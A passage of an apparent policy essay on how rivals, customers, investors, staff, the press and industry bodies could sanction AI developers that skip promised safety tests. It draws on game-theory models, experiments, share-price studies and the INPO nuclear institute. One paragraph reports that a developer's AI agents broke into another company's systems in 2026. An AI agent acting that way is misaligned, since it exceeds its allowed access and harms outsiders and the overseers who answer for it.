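| 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 395 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Never | 0.33 |

A negative speed means the punisher loses progress it had made. In the last row neither firm ever finishes, and the dilemma zone disappears. Han and colleagues conclude that strong punishment can improve safety in a race even if it hurts the punisher as much as the target, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas punishment has to hurt the punisher less than the target.

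That conclusion is hard to apply to an industry with more than two developers. If Firm B slows itself and Firm A equally, Firm C overtakes both. Second-order free riding also returns, because punishers and other safe firms earn the same as long as nobody skips tests. The population can therefore drift towards firms that don't punish, and skipping tests then becomes profitable again.

Punishment is much more effective if it slows the punisher less than the target. Suppose firm B punishes firm A, which lowers A's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and B's from 1 to 0.7. B then overtakes A and wins the prize. For this to happen, A's speed must fall by more than its initial advantage over B plus the speed B loses by punishing.

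Punishment also has to start early enough. In the model it begins one round after the violation, so there is almost no observation lag. With these speeds, B can still win if it starts punishing A after 36 rounds, but after 37 A is too far ahead, even though A would have needed 67 rounds to finish unpunished. This deadline is similar to the critical lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### When punishment goes too far and rewards do better

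A punishment strong enough to let B overtake A works at any risk of disaster, including zero. Safe firms that punish therefore take over even in the lowest zone, where both firms would earn more by skipping the precautions. With *p*ᵣ = 0.1, two unsafe firms earn about 69 each per round and two safe firms earn 51, so the punishment lowers their payoff by about a quarter. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

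Something similar could happen with tests. If one of A's promised tests takes three months and has never found anything, A may be right to drop it. Rivals who punish every omission would pressure A to keep running the useless test, and they might prefer that because the test slows A down.

The 2020 paper also considers rewards. A rewarding firm speeds up a safe rival at some cost to its own speed. If the reward adds *g* to the recipient's speed and costs the giver *k*, rewarding does better than skipping when

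*p*ᵣ > 1 − (1 + *g* − *k*)/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, a reward that adds 1 to the recipient's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's lowers the boundary to 0.67, as does a punishment that slows both firms by 0.75. Unlike the punishment, the reward makes safe firms faster.

A firm does even better by accepting rewards without giving any, so rewarding firms stay rare in the simulations. They help displace unsafe firms, but safe firms that give no rewards then displace them, and firms may start skipping safety tests again. In the lowest zone, the weakness of rewards is useful because it leaves firms free to take shortcuts that benefit them all.

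In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards. Rewards did better only if they slowed the giver substantially and were highly efficient, such as a reward that lowered the giver's speed by 1.5 and raised the recipient's by 3. When both strategies were available, punishers displaced rewarders. Han and colleagues recommend rewards when the risk of a technology is still unclear, and punishment when people can establish early that the risk is high.

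An AI developer could reward a rival that has published its test results by giving it a new testing tool or lending it engineers. A firm might offer these rewards before it knows whether a particular test matters. If the test later proves useless, the industry will have lost some engineering time but won't have slowed any developer down.

### Punishing only broken pledges

Another way to avoid over-regulation is to let firms choose whether they can be punished. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two firms that can agree, before their race starts, to take safety precautions. If either refuses, neither is punished. If both agree and one then skips its precautions, its rival or an outside institution can slow it down.

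The model has five types of firm:

- one makes the pledge and keeps it but doesn't punish cheats;
- one makes the pledge, keeps it and punishes cheats;
- one makes the pledge and breaks it;
- one refuses the pledge and is openly unsafe;
- one refuses the pledge but is always safe.

The first two take precautions only if their rival has made the pledge too. Otherwise they skip precautions from the first round, so they don't lose the half step that ruins a copying firm.

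In the earlier example with *p*ᵣ = 0.6, two firms that keep the pledge earn 51 each per round, minus any cost of making the agreement. An openly unsafe firm earns 30.8 against either of them, because they race too when facing it. With *p*ᵣ = 0.1, the unsafe firm earns about 69, so refusing the pledge is better. Firms therefore want to make the pledge when safety benefits them both and to refuse it otherwise, even if nobody else knows the risk.

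The remaining problem is cheats, firms that make the pledge and break it. With *p*ᵣ = 0.6, a cheat would earn 61 if nobody punished it. In the simulations, some cheats survived when punishing slowed the punisher as much as the target. There was less unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone when punishing reduced the punisher's speed by 0.3 and the target's by 1. Institutional punishment gave similar results to punishment by rivals. Han and colleagues also suggest damaging a cheat's public reputation as a sanction.

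A developer's safety framework is a kind of pledge, and rivals could agree to punish only firms that break their own, without having to settle which tests every developer should run. But a firm could avoid punishment by promising very little, and its honesty about skipping tests would not make outsiders any safer. The model's penalty for refusing to pledge is also a race, which poses the same danger to outsiders as B's trigger strategy. Refusing to share research with firms that make no serious promises would be safer, though probably less effective.

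### When some firms matter more than others

Each firm in these models is equally likely to meet any other, but real developers differ in size and in how many markets, partners and competitors they have. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models safe and unsafe firms on networks of different shapes, where each firm races against its neighbours and sometimes copies one of them.

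On a square grid, where every firm has four neighbours, the results hardly differed from those without a network. On networks where a few firms (hubs) had many links and most had few, unsafe behaviour fell substantially in the dilemma zone but didn't disappear. This is probably because neighbours copy a successful hub. An unsafe hub is soon racing against other unsafe firms, while a safe one keeps earning well as its neighbours become safe too.

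Cimpeanu and colleagues then made the best-connected firms permanently safe. In a short race with a risk in the dilemma zone, converting a small share of firms greatly reduced unsafe behaviour among the rest. This suggests that persuading one influential developer to test could achieve more than persuading several minor ones.

The benefit of unequal networks depends on the debatable assumption that a firm's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its links. The benefit nearly vanished when the simulations divided each firm's total by its number of links. The simulated populations had 100 to about 1,000 firms, many more than there are leading AI developers. The model also leaves out punishment, so it can't show which firms to sanction, only whose example matters.

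### How people play the race

Evolutionary models assume that successful behaviour spreads, but people may not behave that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a short version of the race on 340 people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant, and the two saw each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

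In each round, the two players each chose "safe" and moved one step, or "unsafe" and moved 1.5 steps. If both chose safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the safe player earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

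Winners could lose all their earnings, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had been unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Losers kept their smaller earnings even if they had been unsafe.

If both players were always safe, each could expect to earn 59 units. The table compares this with the earnings of two players who were always unsafe, and shows how often people chose "unsafe". The prediction comes from an evolutionary model of the game as reconstructed in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026). The model assumes strong pressure to copy success.

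| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both are always unsafe | Predicted unsafe choices | Observed unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 2% | 56% |

People responded to risk much less than the model predicted. In a planned comparison, Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the two higher risk levels. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices either. The evolutionary model matched the results better when its players made many random choices, which is a reason not to take the sharp zone boundaries literally.

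The rules may explain the result at 90%. Suppose one player is unsafe once in nine rounds and the other never is. The unsafe player wins the race with only a 10% risk of losing the prize, and expects about 99 units instead of 59. A high penalty for constant neglect may therefore fail to deter a single shortcut if any lead wins the race. Firm A's decision to skip one test is closer to a single shortcut than to constant neglect.

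Participants were much more likely to act unsafely after their opponent had, with odds about 2.4 times as high in a regression that controlled for the player's own last move and position in the race. This analysis was exploratory, and it can't show whether people were retaliating, trying to keep up or imitating. Any of these would be a problem for a system of sanctions. If a journalist reveals that A skipped a test and nobody punishes A, rivals may conclude that they should skip theirs too.

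The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had been safe in a round, players who were ahead were less likely to become unsafe, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who were ahead tended to choose unsafe moves more often.

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models and compared them with the human players. In the first five rounds, the models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%. Humans averaged 56%. GPT-5.4-nano was close at 54%, but a model could match the human average and still play differently. A clustering method found eleven patterns of play across the games. The human games covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's games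 fell into only two.

The models' choices also changed easily with the persona they were given. In the models tested with a range of personas, describing the company's executive as more willing to take risks raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues checked comprehension in detail only for another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for people when testing how developers would respond to sanctions.

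Neither experiment let players punish each other. The experiments show how strong the temptation is, but no one has yet tested whether slowing a violator would reduce it.

### What rivals can actually do

Applying the model requires working out how much speed A gains. Suppose A takes a year to produce each model, including three months for the test. Skipping the test cuts this to nine months, so *s* is 12/9, or about 1.33. To cancel A's advantage, rivals would have to reduce its speed by a quarter, adding three months per model. They would have to slow A further if punishing it also slowed them.

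Han and colleagues mention reporting misconduct to the authorities or the media and refusing to share or collaborate. Rivals could also try to take A's staff or supplies. The judgements in the table are rough, and the law varies between countries.

| Act | Likely effect on A's speed | Cost to the rival | Lawful and credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticising or reporting A | Small, unless others act | Scrutiny of its own tests | Yes, if the claims are accurate |
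| Ending research cooperation | Usually small | Loss of A's contribution | Usually, if the rival acts alone and breaks no contract |
| Hiring A's staff | Large if a key team leaves | Salaries, in return for skilled staff | Usually, if the rival doesn't take trade secrets |
| Withholding chips, computing power or software | Potentially very large | Lost sales and possible lawsuits | Only for a supplier, and within its contracts and competition law |
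| Hacking or sabotage | Potentially very large | Criminal liability | No |

Ending cooperation is the easiest threat to believe, because B can carry it out alone and at once. But leading developers probably share little that would save a competitor three months. B should keep sending A urgent warnings about security flaws, since withholding them could endanger A's users, but it could withhold early access to tools or places on joint projects.

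Hiring A's researchers could slow A much more, and B gains from it. B's threat to hire them is therefore credible, but it is a poor deterrent because B would want to hire them even if A had run every test. A sanction deters A only if A can avoid it by testing. Losing staff meets this condition when researchers leave because A skipped the test, so it is mostly the researchers who decide whether to impose this sanction. B can help by promising jobs to people who resign over safety.

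Competitors that also supply A have the most powerful lawful sanction. For example, a competitor may sell A cloud computing, and cutting A's computing power by a quarter could plausibly delay A by three months. But the supplier would lose revenue, A could sue if the contract didn't allow the cut, and others could doubt the supplier's motives.

A clause agreed in advance would reduce these problems. The supply contract could require A to run its published tests. If an independent evaluator found that A hadn't run them, A would lose priority for new computing capacity until it did. The supplier controls its own allocation of capacity, so it could start the sanction without a court, though A could still challenge it in court. Delaying new capacity is also easier to reverse than cutting off existing services, which matters if the accusation turns out to be wrong.

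## Getting customers, investors, staff and the public to react

Customers don't have to be public-spirited to punish a firm. A customer that leaves Firm A for a product it trusts more expects to be better off, whereas a supplier that delays A's new computing capacity loses revenue. Punishment by customers therefore avoids the free riding that discourages rivals from acting. But customers leave only over things that matter to them, and the test in the example protects other people.

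### How much a good name has to be worth

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) explain when a firm will keep a promise that no court enforces. They assume that buyers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it, and that if a firm sells any buyer a poor product at the price of a good one, all buyers find out and never trust its promises again.

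Even this severe punishment fails in a perfectly competitive market, where the price falls to the cost of production. A firm there earns no extra profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Klein and Leffler conclude that customers must pay more than a good product costs to make, because only the extra profit gives the firm a reason to stay honest.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derives the size of this premium. Suppose that serving a customer for a quarter costs A *c* if it runs its safety tests and *c*₀ if it skips them, and that the customer pays *p*. Let *r* be the interest rate per quarter, so the discount factor is 1/(1 + *r*). If A always tests, its profits are worth

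(*p* − *c*) × (1 + *r*)/*r*

today. If it skips the tests and its customers find out and leave after one quarter, it earns *p* − *c*₀ once. Testing is at least as profitable if

*p* ≥ *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀).

The working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, also covers buyers who take *n* periods to notice poor quality. The condition becomes

*p* ≥ *c* + [(1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1] × (*c* − *c*₀).

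This is the earlier condition for repeated skipping, with *c* − *c*₀ as A's gain per quarter and the premium as its loss. Here the loss comes from customers, who can take away only the profit they were giving A, so a firm with thin margins has little to fear from them.

Suppose *c* = 100 and *c*₀ = 90. The table shows the premium A needs if it is patient, with a discount factor of 0.95 per quarter, and if it is impatient, with the effective factor of 0.81 from the earlier example.

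| Quarters until customers find out | Premium needed, factor 0.95 | Premium needed, factor 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 44.0 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 115.4 |

If customers discover cheating after three months, a price premium of 0.5 percent keeps a patient firm honest. If they discover it only when harm appears three years later, the patient firm needs a premium of 8.5 percent. An impatient firm would have to charge more than twice its costs, which few customers would pay if a rival offered something similar for less.

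Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may not be able to judge even after purchase. In another version of the formula, buyers notice the true quality in each period only with some probability, and the premium is *r*(*c* − *c*₀) divided by that probability. If A's customers have a 5% chance per quarter of noticing that it no longer tests, the patient firm needs a premium of 10.5, more than the 10 it would save by skipping the tests.

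A developer can have a lot to lose even if it has never made an overall profit. Klein and Leffler compare the price only with costs that the firm could recover by closing down. A developer can't recover the money it spent on training a model by leaving the market, so whatever customers pay above the running costs is worth protecting. Klein and Leffler treat heavy advertising similarly, since money spent on a brand brings a return only while customers trust it.

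A legal minimum can also make reputation more effective. If a law forced every developer to run half the tests, *c*₀ would rise from 90 to 95. Skipping the other half would save only 5, and every premium in the table would halve. Shapiro finds that minimum quality standards have this effect in general, though they also remove cheap products that some buyers would have preferred.

All of this assumes that buyers want the quality they are paying for. A hospital may pay extra for a model that doesn't invent drug doses, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen. If it won't pay for that test, developer A loses no premium by skipping it.

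### Punishing on behalf of someone else

People sometimes punish a cheat who has never cheated them. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) asks how this could work among self-interested people who keep changing partners. A cheat may never meet the victim again, so any punishment has to come from others.

Kandori shows that a community can sustain cooperation even if its members know only what has happened to them personally. Cheating is deterred by the threat that it will spread: someone who has been cheated starts cheating others, who do the same, until the cheating reaches the person who started it. Carrying out this threat hurts everyone else it reaches too, just as B would hurt others by carrying out its threat to skip its own tests if A does.

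His second result requires more information but does less damage. Each member has a label, such as "in good standing", that changes according to a fixed rule after each meeting. Members punish anyone with a bad label, and a member who refuses can get a bad label too. With a suitable rule, the community can sustain any outcome that benefits all its members. A public record of skipped tests could serve as such a label if customers agreed to check it before signing a contract.

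The members of Kandori's community protect one another because any of them might meet the cheat next, and each is a potential trading partner for the others. But the people most at risk when developer A skips a safety test may never buy anything from A or its customers, so nobody in the community loses a trading partner by ignoring them.

Buyers should therefore punish harm to themselves more readily than harm to strangers. Researchers have tested this with share prices.

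### What share prices reveal

An event study compares a company's share price after some news with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. The difference is an estimate of how much the news changed investors' view of future profits. Researchers then subtract fines, compensation and other legal costs, and count the rest as the loss of reputation.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) uses an unusual feature of British financial regulation. Between 2001 and January 2011, the regulators normally kept an investigation secret until they had finished it. They then announced the misconduct and the penalty together, so the whole market reaction should appear within a few days.

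Armour and colleagues began with 341 cases. They removed those that involved individuals or unlisted firms, those where news had leaked, and those where something else could have moved the share price. In 26 of the remaining 40, the firm had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable financial products. In the other 14, it had harmed third parties, for example by failing to guard against money laundering. The table gives averages as a percentage of the firm's market value, over three days around the announcement.

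| | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | 0 |
| Change after subtracting penalties | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Firms that harmed their own customers or investors lost far more in reputation than in penalties, but firms that harmed third parties lost no measurable reputation, even though their fines were slightly larger. The small gain in the last column could be chance. Armour and colleagues also suggest that investors may have been relieved that the regulator found nothing worse.

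The second column suggests that investors did not expect customers to see a bank's neglect of its money-laundering checks as a sign of general carelessness and leave to protect themselves. This weakens the argument that AI customers might react that way if A skipped a test for harm to strangers.

The sample is only fourteen cases, all from one country's financial markets. But the pattern persisted when Armour and colleagues restored many of the excluded cases, for a total of 80. They also found that larger firms lost a smaller share of their value, possibly because investors already knew more about them. Reputational sanctions might likewise hurt the biggest AI developers less, relative to their size.

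Pollution harms strangers more plainly than money laundering does, and the results are similar. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies lost market value when news of a violation came out, but that these losses were about the size of the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample contained 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, of which 148 had a documented fine.

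The first report of an allegation cut a company's share value by an average of 1.69%. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of market value, more than the average 0.62% loss in share value, so they could account for the entire loss. When Karpoff and colleagues left out cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss appeared reputational, but they couldn't distinguish that share from zero. Losses were larger when the eventual fine was larger, and did not depend on the type of harm.

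For comparison, Mirova cites the same researchers' earlier estimate that reputational damage accounts for more than 90% of firms' losses from committing fraud. Fraud victims usually do business with the firm, unlike most people living downstream of its factory.

There is little sign so far that investors react more harshly to pollution than they used to. Mirova points out that the pollution sample ends before social media and the growth of sustainable investing, either of which could have made investors less forgiving. But Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the original result and then repeated the study with newer data. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational penalty was again insignificant on average.

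In VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because reputational losses won't add to those penalties. This weakens the case for relying on reputation instead of regulators to protect third parties. All of these studies also examined cases where someone had alleged actual misconduct, so the reaction to a skipped test would probably be even weaker.

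### A harm that customers discovered late

The reaction can be enormous when a product turns out to have hurt its users. The drug company Merck began selling Vioxx, an arthritis drug, in 1999. It withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 because a trial had shown that Vioxx increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck's shares fell by nearly 27% that day, cutting its market value by $25 billion, according to CNN/Money's *Merck yanks arthritis drug Vioxx* (2004). The Los Angeles Times (2004) put the loss at almost $27 billion.

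The $25 billion that Merck lost in a day was about ten years' worth of Vioxx sales, which were nearly $2.5 billion a year. Some of that loss was profit that Merck would no longer earn from the drug, and some was the expected cost of lawsuits. The immediate costs were much smaller. The Los Angeles Times' *Merck Profit Falls 29% on Vioxx Recall* reported that the recall, returned stock and lost sales reduced profit for the quarter by $553 million. These figures don't show how much of the $25 billion was due to lost trust.

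The timing of the reaction is better evidence about deterrence than its size. According to California Healthline's *Merck Withdraws Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*, a report in a leading medical journal found signs of heart risk from Vioxx in 2001. Merck added the finding to the drug's label in April 2002, at the regulator's request. Later studies also found more heart attacks, but experts disagreed about what the data meant. When Merck withdrew the drug, about two million people were still taking it.

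A public warning on the label about customers' own health didn't make most of them stop taking the drug in two and a half years. Many patients probably never read the warning, and those who did had a doctor telling them the drug was worth taking. Customers of an AI developer would find a missing safety test even harder to interpret, because it isn't evidence of any particular danger.

A loss also deters less when it comes years later. Merck's loss came about five years after it launched Vioxx. At a quarterly discount factor of 0.95, a $25 billion loss that is sure to come five years after launch counts as $9 billion at launch, and at a factor of 0.81 it counts as less than $0.4 billion. The Vioxx case involved late evidence of harm rather than a skipped test, but the arithmetic would be the same for Firm A.

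### When the press does the checking

Most customers won't read a system card, but they may read a news story about one. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models an industry in which journalists are the only check on developers. In the model, developers choose whether to spend more to make a safe product, and users choose whether to adopt it.

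A user can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow either good or bad media. Good media investigate and are right about a developer with probability *q*, but following them costs the user something, such as a subscription. Bad media are free and guess, so they are right half the time.

In one of the paper's examples, a developer earns 0.4 when a user adopts its product and pays 0.1 to make the product safe. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The good press is right 90% of the time and costs 0.05. The average payoffs are as follows.

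| What the user does | User, safe product | User, unsafe product | Developer, safe product | Developer, unsafe product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts nothing | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Adopts everything | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Follows the bad press | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Follows the good press | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Only the last row gives a developer a reason to be safe. In each of the others, it saves 0.1 by being unsafe and loses no users. If a share *x* of users follow the good press, safety pays when

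*x* × (2*q* − 1) × 0.4 > 0.1.

If the good press is right 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9), the share of users who follow it has to exceed 31% for developers to be better off being safe. If it is right only 70% of the time, the share has to exceed 62%. Below an accuracy of 62.5%, developers aren't better off being safe even if every user follows the good press, because too many safe developers get bad reviews and too many unsafe ones get good reviews.

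Users must also find the good press worth paying for, and with these payoffs they do only when between about 30% and 88% of developers are safe. If fewer are safe, users do better to adopt nothing, and if more are safe, they save the 0.05 and adopt everything, which makes it profitable to be unsafe again. In their simulations, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that the industry often kept cycling without settling into a stable state. After a scandal, users go back to reading the newspapers, developers become safer, and users gradually stop reading again.

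In the simulations, cooperation between users and developers broke down when information cost more than about 0.35 or safety cost more than about 0.25. When information was more expensive, the press also had to be more accurate. The outcome also depended on the starting point. In one example, the industry kept cycling if half of the developers were safe at first, but if only 45% were, all of them ended up making unsafe products that nobody adopted. Of more than a million starting points, 39% led to this collapse. A version with a limited number of players who sometimes tried a new strategy at random could recover from it.

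The paper gives three examples of companies that gave way after bad publicity. Google adjusted its AI search summaries in 2024 after one suggested putting glue on pizza. Apple apologised and asked for users' consent after the Guardian reported that contractors had listened to private Siri recordings. OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it, after Vox revealed them. The examples show that publicity can work, but not how often it fails. The problems were also easy to fix, and none required a company to hold back a product for three months.

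The model covers only harm to the person using the product, as Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge. The press loses its influence if the harm falls on someone else. If users gain 0.4 from a product whether or not it is safe, those who adopt everything earn 0.4, while those who follow the good press earn 0.31 if the product is safe and less if it isn't. Selfish users would stop paying for reports about safety. Readers who care about strangers might still pay, and so might a foundation, but the developer loses sales only if those readers also change what they buy.

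### Reading the reactions to AI incidents

OpenAI's reported revenue kept rising after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That rules out a mass departure of customers, but the incident may still have slowed the company's growth. For example, if a developer's revenue would have grown from 100 to 130 without an incident but grows only to 120, the incident has cost it 10 in revenue.

Some of the loss would not show at first. A company that signed a one-year contract in June can't leave until the following June, and a bank that starts looking for a second supplier may take months to move any work. Meanwhile, new customers keep arriving because the product has improved. Some may have seen the break-in as proof of how capable the agents were.

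The event studies also suggest that this incident was a poor test of customers' loyalty. The victim was another company, so most of OpenAI's customers suffered no harm. Customers who ignore a break-in at another firm might react differently if an agent deleted their own records.

Measuring the penalty requires knowing what would have happened without the incident. Comparing OpenAI's growth with a rival's helps, unless the incident also put customers off the rival. Invoices from companies that buy from several developers would be better, because they would show whether spending moved from one developer to another in the weeks after the news. Researchers could also ask customers whether they had switched and why, though people who say they care about safety don't always buy accordingly.

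Share prices are not yet much help in measuring investors' reactions. Armour and colleagues used 260 trading days before each company's announcement to estimate how its shares normally moved. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only eleven days when it announced its training delay, which is too short a history for this method.

Departures are also hard to interpret. A researcher may resign after an incident because of a better offer, or stay because their shares have not yet vested. Comparing the resignation rate among safety staff with the same team's rate a year earlier and with the rates of other teams in the firm would be more informative than reading one person's farewell letter. The share of candidates who turn down a job offer would be more informative too, but outsiders rarely see it.

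### What each audience is good for

Anyone planning an informal sanction has to decide whom to tell first. The judgements in this table are rough.

| Audience | What it notices | What it mostly values | How soon it can act | How long it remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Failures in their own work | Price, reliability, their own data | At renewal, or at once if switching is easy | Until the product seems reliable again |
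| Investors | News and accounts | Future profit | Within minutes | As long as profit is at stake |
| Public | Major news stories | Its own safety | Days for protest, years for votes | Weeks, or much longer after a disaster |
| Staff | Often the omission itself | Pay, interesting work and, for some, the people at risk | Weeks | Probably years, while they stay in the field |

The most promising customers are those responsible for other people's safety. A health ministry that buys A's model would also have to deal with an epidemic that the model helped to start, so a pathogen test protects it directly. It can require the test in its contract without waiting for a scandal. Insurers and large banks may have similar reasons to require testing, but an ordinary software company has few unless its own customers start asking for it.

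Investors' reactions depend mostly on what they expect others to do. If they think customers will stay and no court will act, news that A skipped a test shouldn't move its share price, however strongly they disapprove. Pension funds are a partial exception because they own small stakes in almost every large company. An accident that damaged the wider economy would cost a pension fund far more than it could gain from A's early launch. The fund could press A's board to keep testing, although each fund would prefer that another make the effort.

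Members of the public have the strongest motive to react, since they are often the third parties the test is meant to protect, but they have the least means of putting pressure on A. Someone who doesn't use A's product can't cancel a subscription, and most of A's revenue may come from companies that don't care about public opinion. Public anger probably has the most effect through politicians, but then A is responding to the threat of a law rather than to reputational damage.

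Staff may be the best group to rely on to react when A skips a test that protects people outside the firm. They find out early, and a researcher who has worked on AI risk for years is more likely than a customer to care about outsiders. Staff can also cost A money without resigning. If A employs 500 researchers at $1 million a year each and has to pay them 20% more to stay because they no longer trust it, that costs $100 million a year. If launching a quarter early is worth $400 million to A, the higher pay would have to last at least four years to cancel the gain.

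Researchers might keep distrusting a developer that skipped safety tests if they talk to one another and remember what it skipped. But generous pay also attracts people who don't mind. If the developer can replace everyone who objects, it no longer has to pay extra to recruit, and it loses the employees most likely to report the next skipped test.

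## Running an industry body that monitors and expels

Customers, investors and staff decide separately whether to punish Firm A, and A may hold out until they all stop. Developers could instead fund a body that inspects every firm and applies penalties its members agreed on before anyone broke a promise.

### Paying for punishment in advance

In the public goods example, cancelling A's gain of 12 took 4 units of punishment, and there was a 35% chance that B, C and D would each leave the punishing to the others. If all four firms instead pay 1 unit each into a fund at the start, the money is already there when A skips a test, so no firm saves anything by letting A go unpunished.

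With a shared inspectorate, the firms also need to judge the evidence only once. If three rivals investigated A separately, they might reach different verdicts, and A could dismiss all three as competitors. Retaliation discouraged players from punishing in the experiments, but A would find it harder to retaliate against an inspectorate, which has no customers to poach.

Free riding doesn't disappear, because a firm can refuse to join, or leave when the body tries to punish it. The most the body can take from A is therefore the value of its membership plus anything A has deposited with it. Suppose expulsion lowers A's payoff by *M* every quarter, starting next quarter. With a discount factor of 0.95, that is a total loss of 19*M* in present value. If the body has an even chance of catching A, the expected loss from expulsion outweighs a gain of 4 when *M* is at least 0.42. For an impatient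 firm with a discount factor of 0.81, *M* has to be at least 1.9.

Expulsion also ends the body's influence over A. Once A is out, it can skip every later test without losing anything more, so the body has good reason to try smaller penalties first.

### Why firms would want to police each other

Suppose customers can't tell four AI developers apart, and news that one of them, A, skipped a safety test costs the industry 12 in lost business, or 3 per firm. A ignores the 9 that B, C and D lose when it decides whether to test. Those three would gain by spending anything up to 9 between them to stop A from skipping the test. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes more generally that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

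The economist Jean Tirole modelled this kind of shared reputation in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). In the model, outsiders see only part of each member's record, so they also judge a member by its group's past behaviour. If the group has a bad reputation, a member gains little by behaving well because outsiders expect the worst, so it behaves badly and the reputation persists. New members face the same incentive, so a single burst of misconduct can leave a group with bad behaviour and a bad reputation long after the culprits have left.

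A shared reputation can therefore be a lasting sanction, but most of the harm falls on firms that did nothing wrong. This gives them a motive to set up an inspectorate before the first scandal. The motive is weaker if customers can tell the firms apart, because one firm may then gain from another's disgrace.

### What lasting schemes have in common

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries, mostly without a government enforcing the rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet:

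- everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends;
- the rules suit local conditions, and costs are in proportion to benefits;
- most people who have to follow the rules can help change them;
- monitors are users themselves or answer to the users;
- penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and number of offences;
- members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply;
- the government lets them organise;
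- in large systems, small groups sit inside bigger ones.

Graduated penalties make sense when people break rules by mistake or in an emergency. In Japanese villages that shared mountain land, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules could demand cash and sake. This showed the offender that somebody was watching and showed the neighbours that offenders get caught, without driving anyone out of the village.

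An AI developer's first lapse might bring a private notice and a month to run the test. A second could bring a published finding, and later ones a fine deducted from the firm's deposit and finally expulsion. But a mild first penalty lets every firm commit one violation with little consequence, and in a race one may be enough to get ahead. Mild penalties suit late paperwork and honest mistakes. If a firm knowingly releases a model without running a promised test, the first penalty should exceed what the firm gained.

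Ostrom's condition about monitors is also harder to apply here. A fisherman who pays a warden wants the warden to be strict, because overfishing reduces his own catch. Developers that pay an inspector might all prefer fewer tests, since most of the harm from unsafe AI falls on outsiders. An inspector who answers only to the developers could end up protecting them from public scrutiny.

### The nuclear operators' institute

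American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Every company licensed to operate a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. INPO describes its methods in two reports, dated September 2007 and January 2025. The second is part of a 2026 report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), titled *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

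According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), teams of 15 to 20 people, including some from other utilities, inspected each plant about every two years. They watched operators at work and in simulators. In 2006, members lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments. Its 2007 budget was $81.6 million, or about $3 million per member, and most of it came from dues based on how many plants each member ran. INPO now also monitors plants' operating data between visits.

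After each inspection, INPO rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced) and privately tells the utility's chief executive the rating. Members may not pass the reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, because INPO believes staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. Customers therefore can't use the ratings to punish a bad operator.

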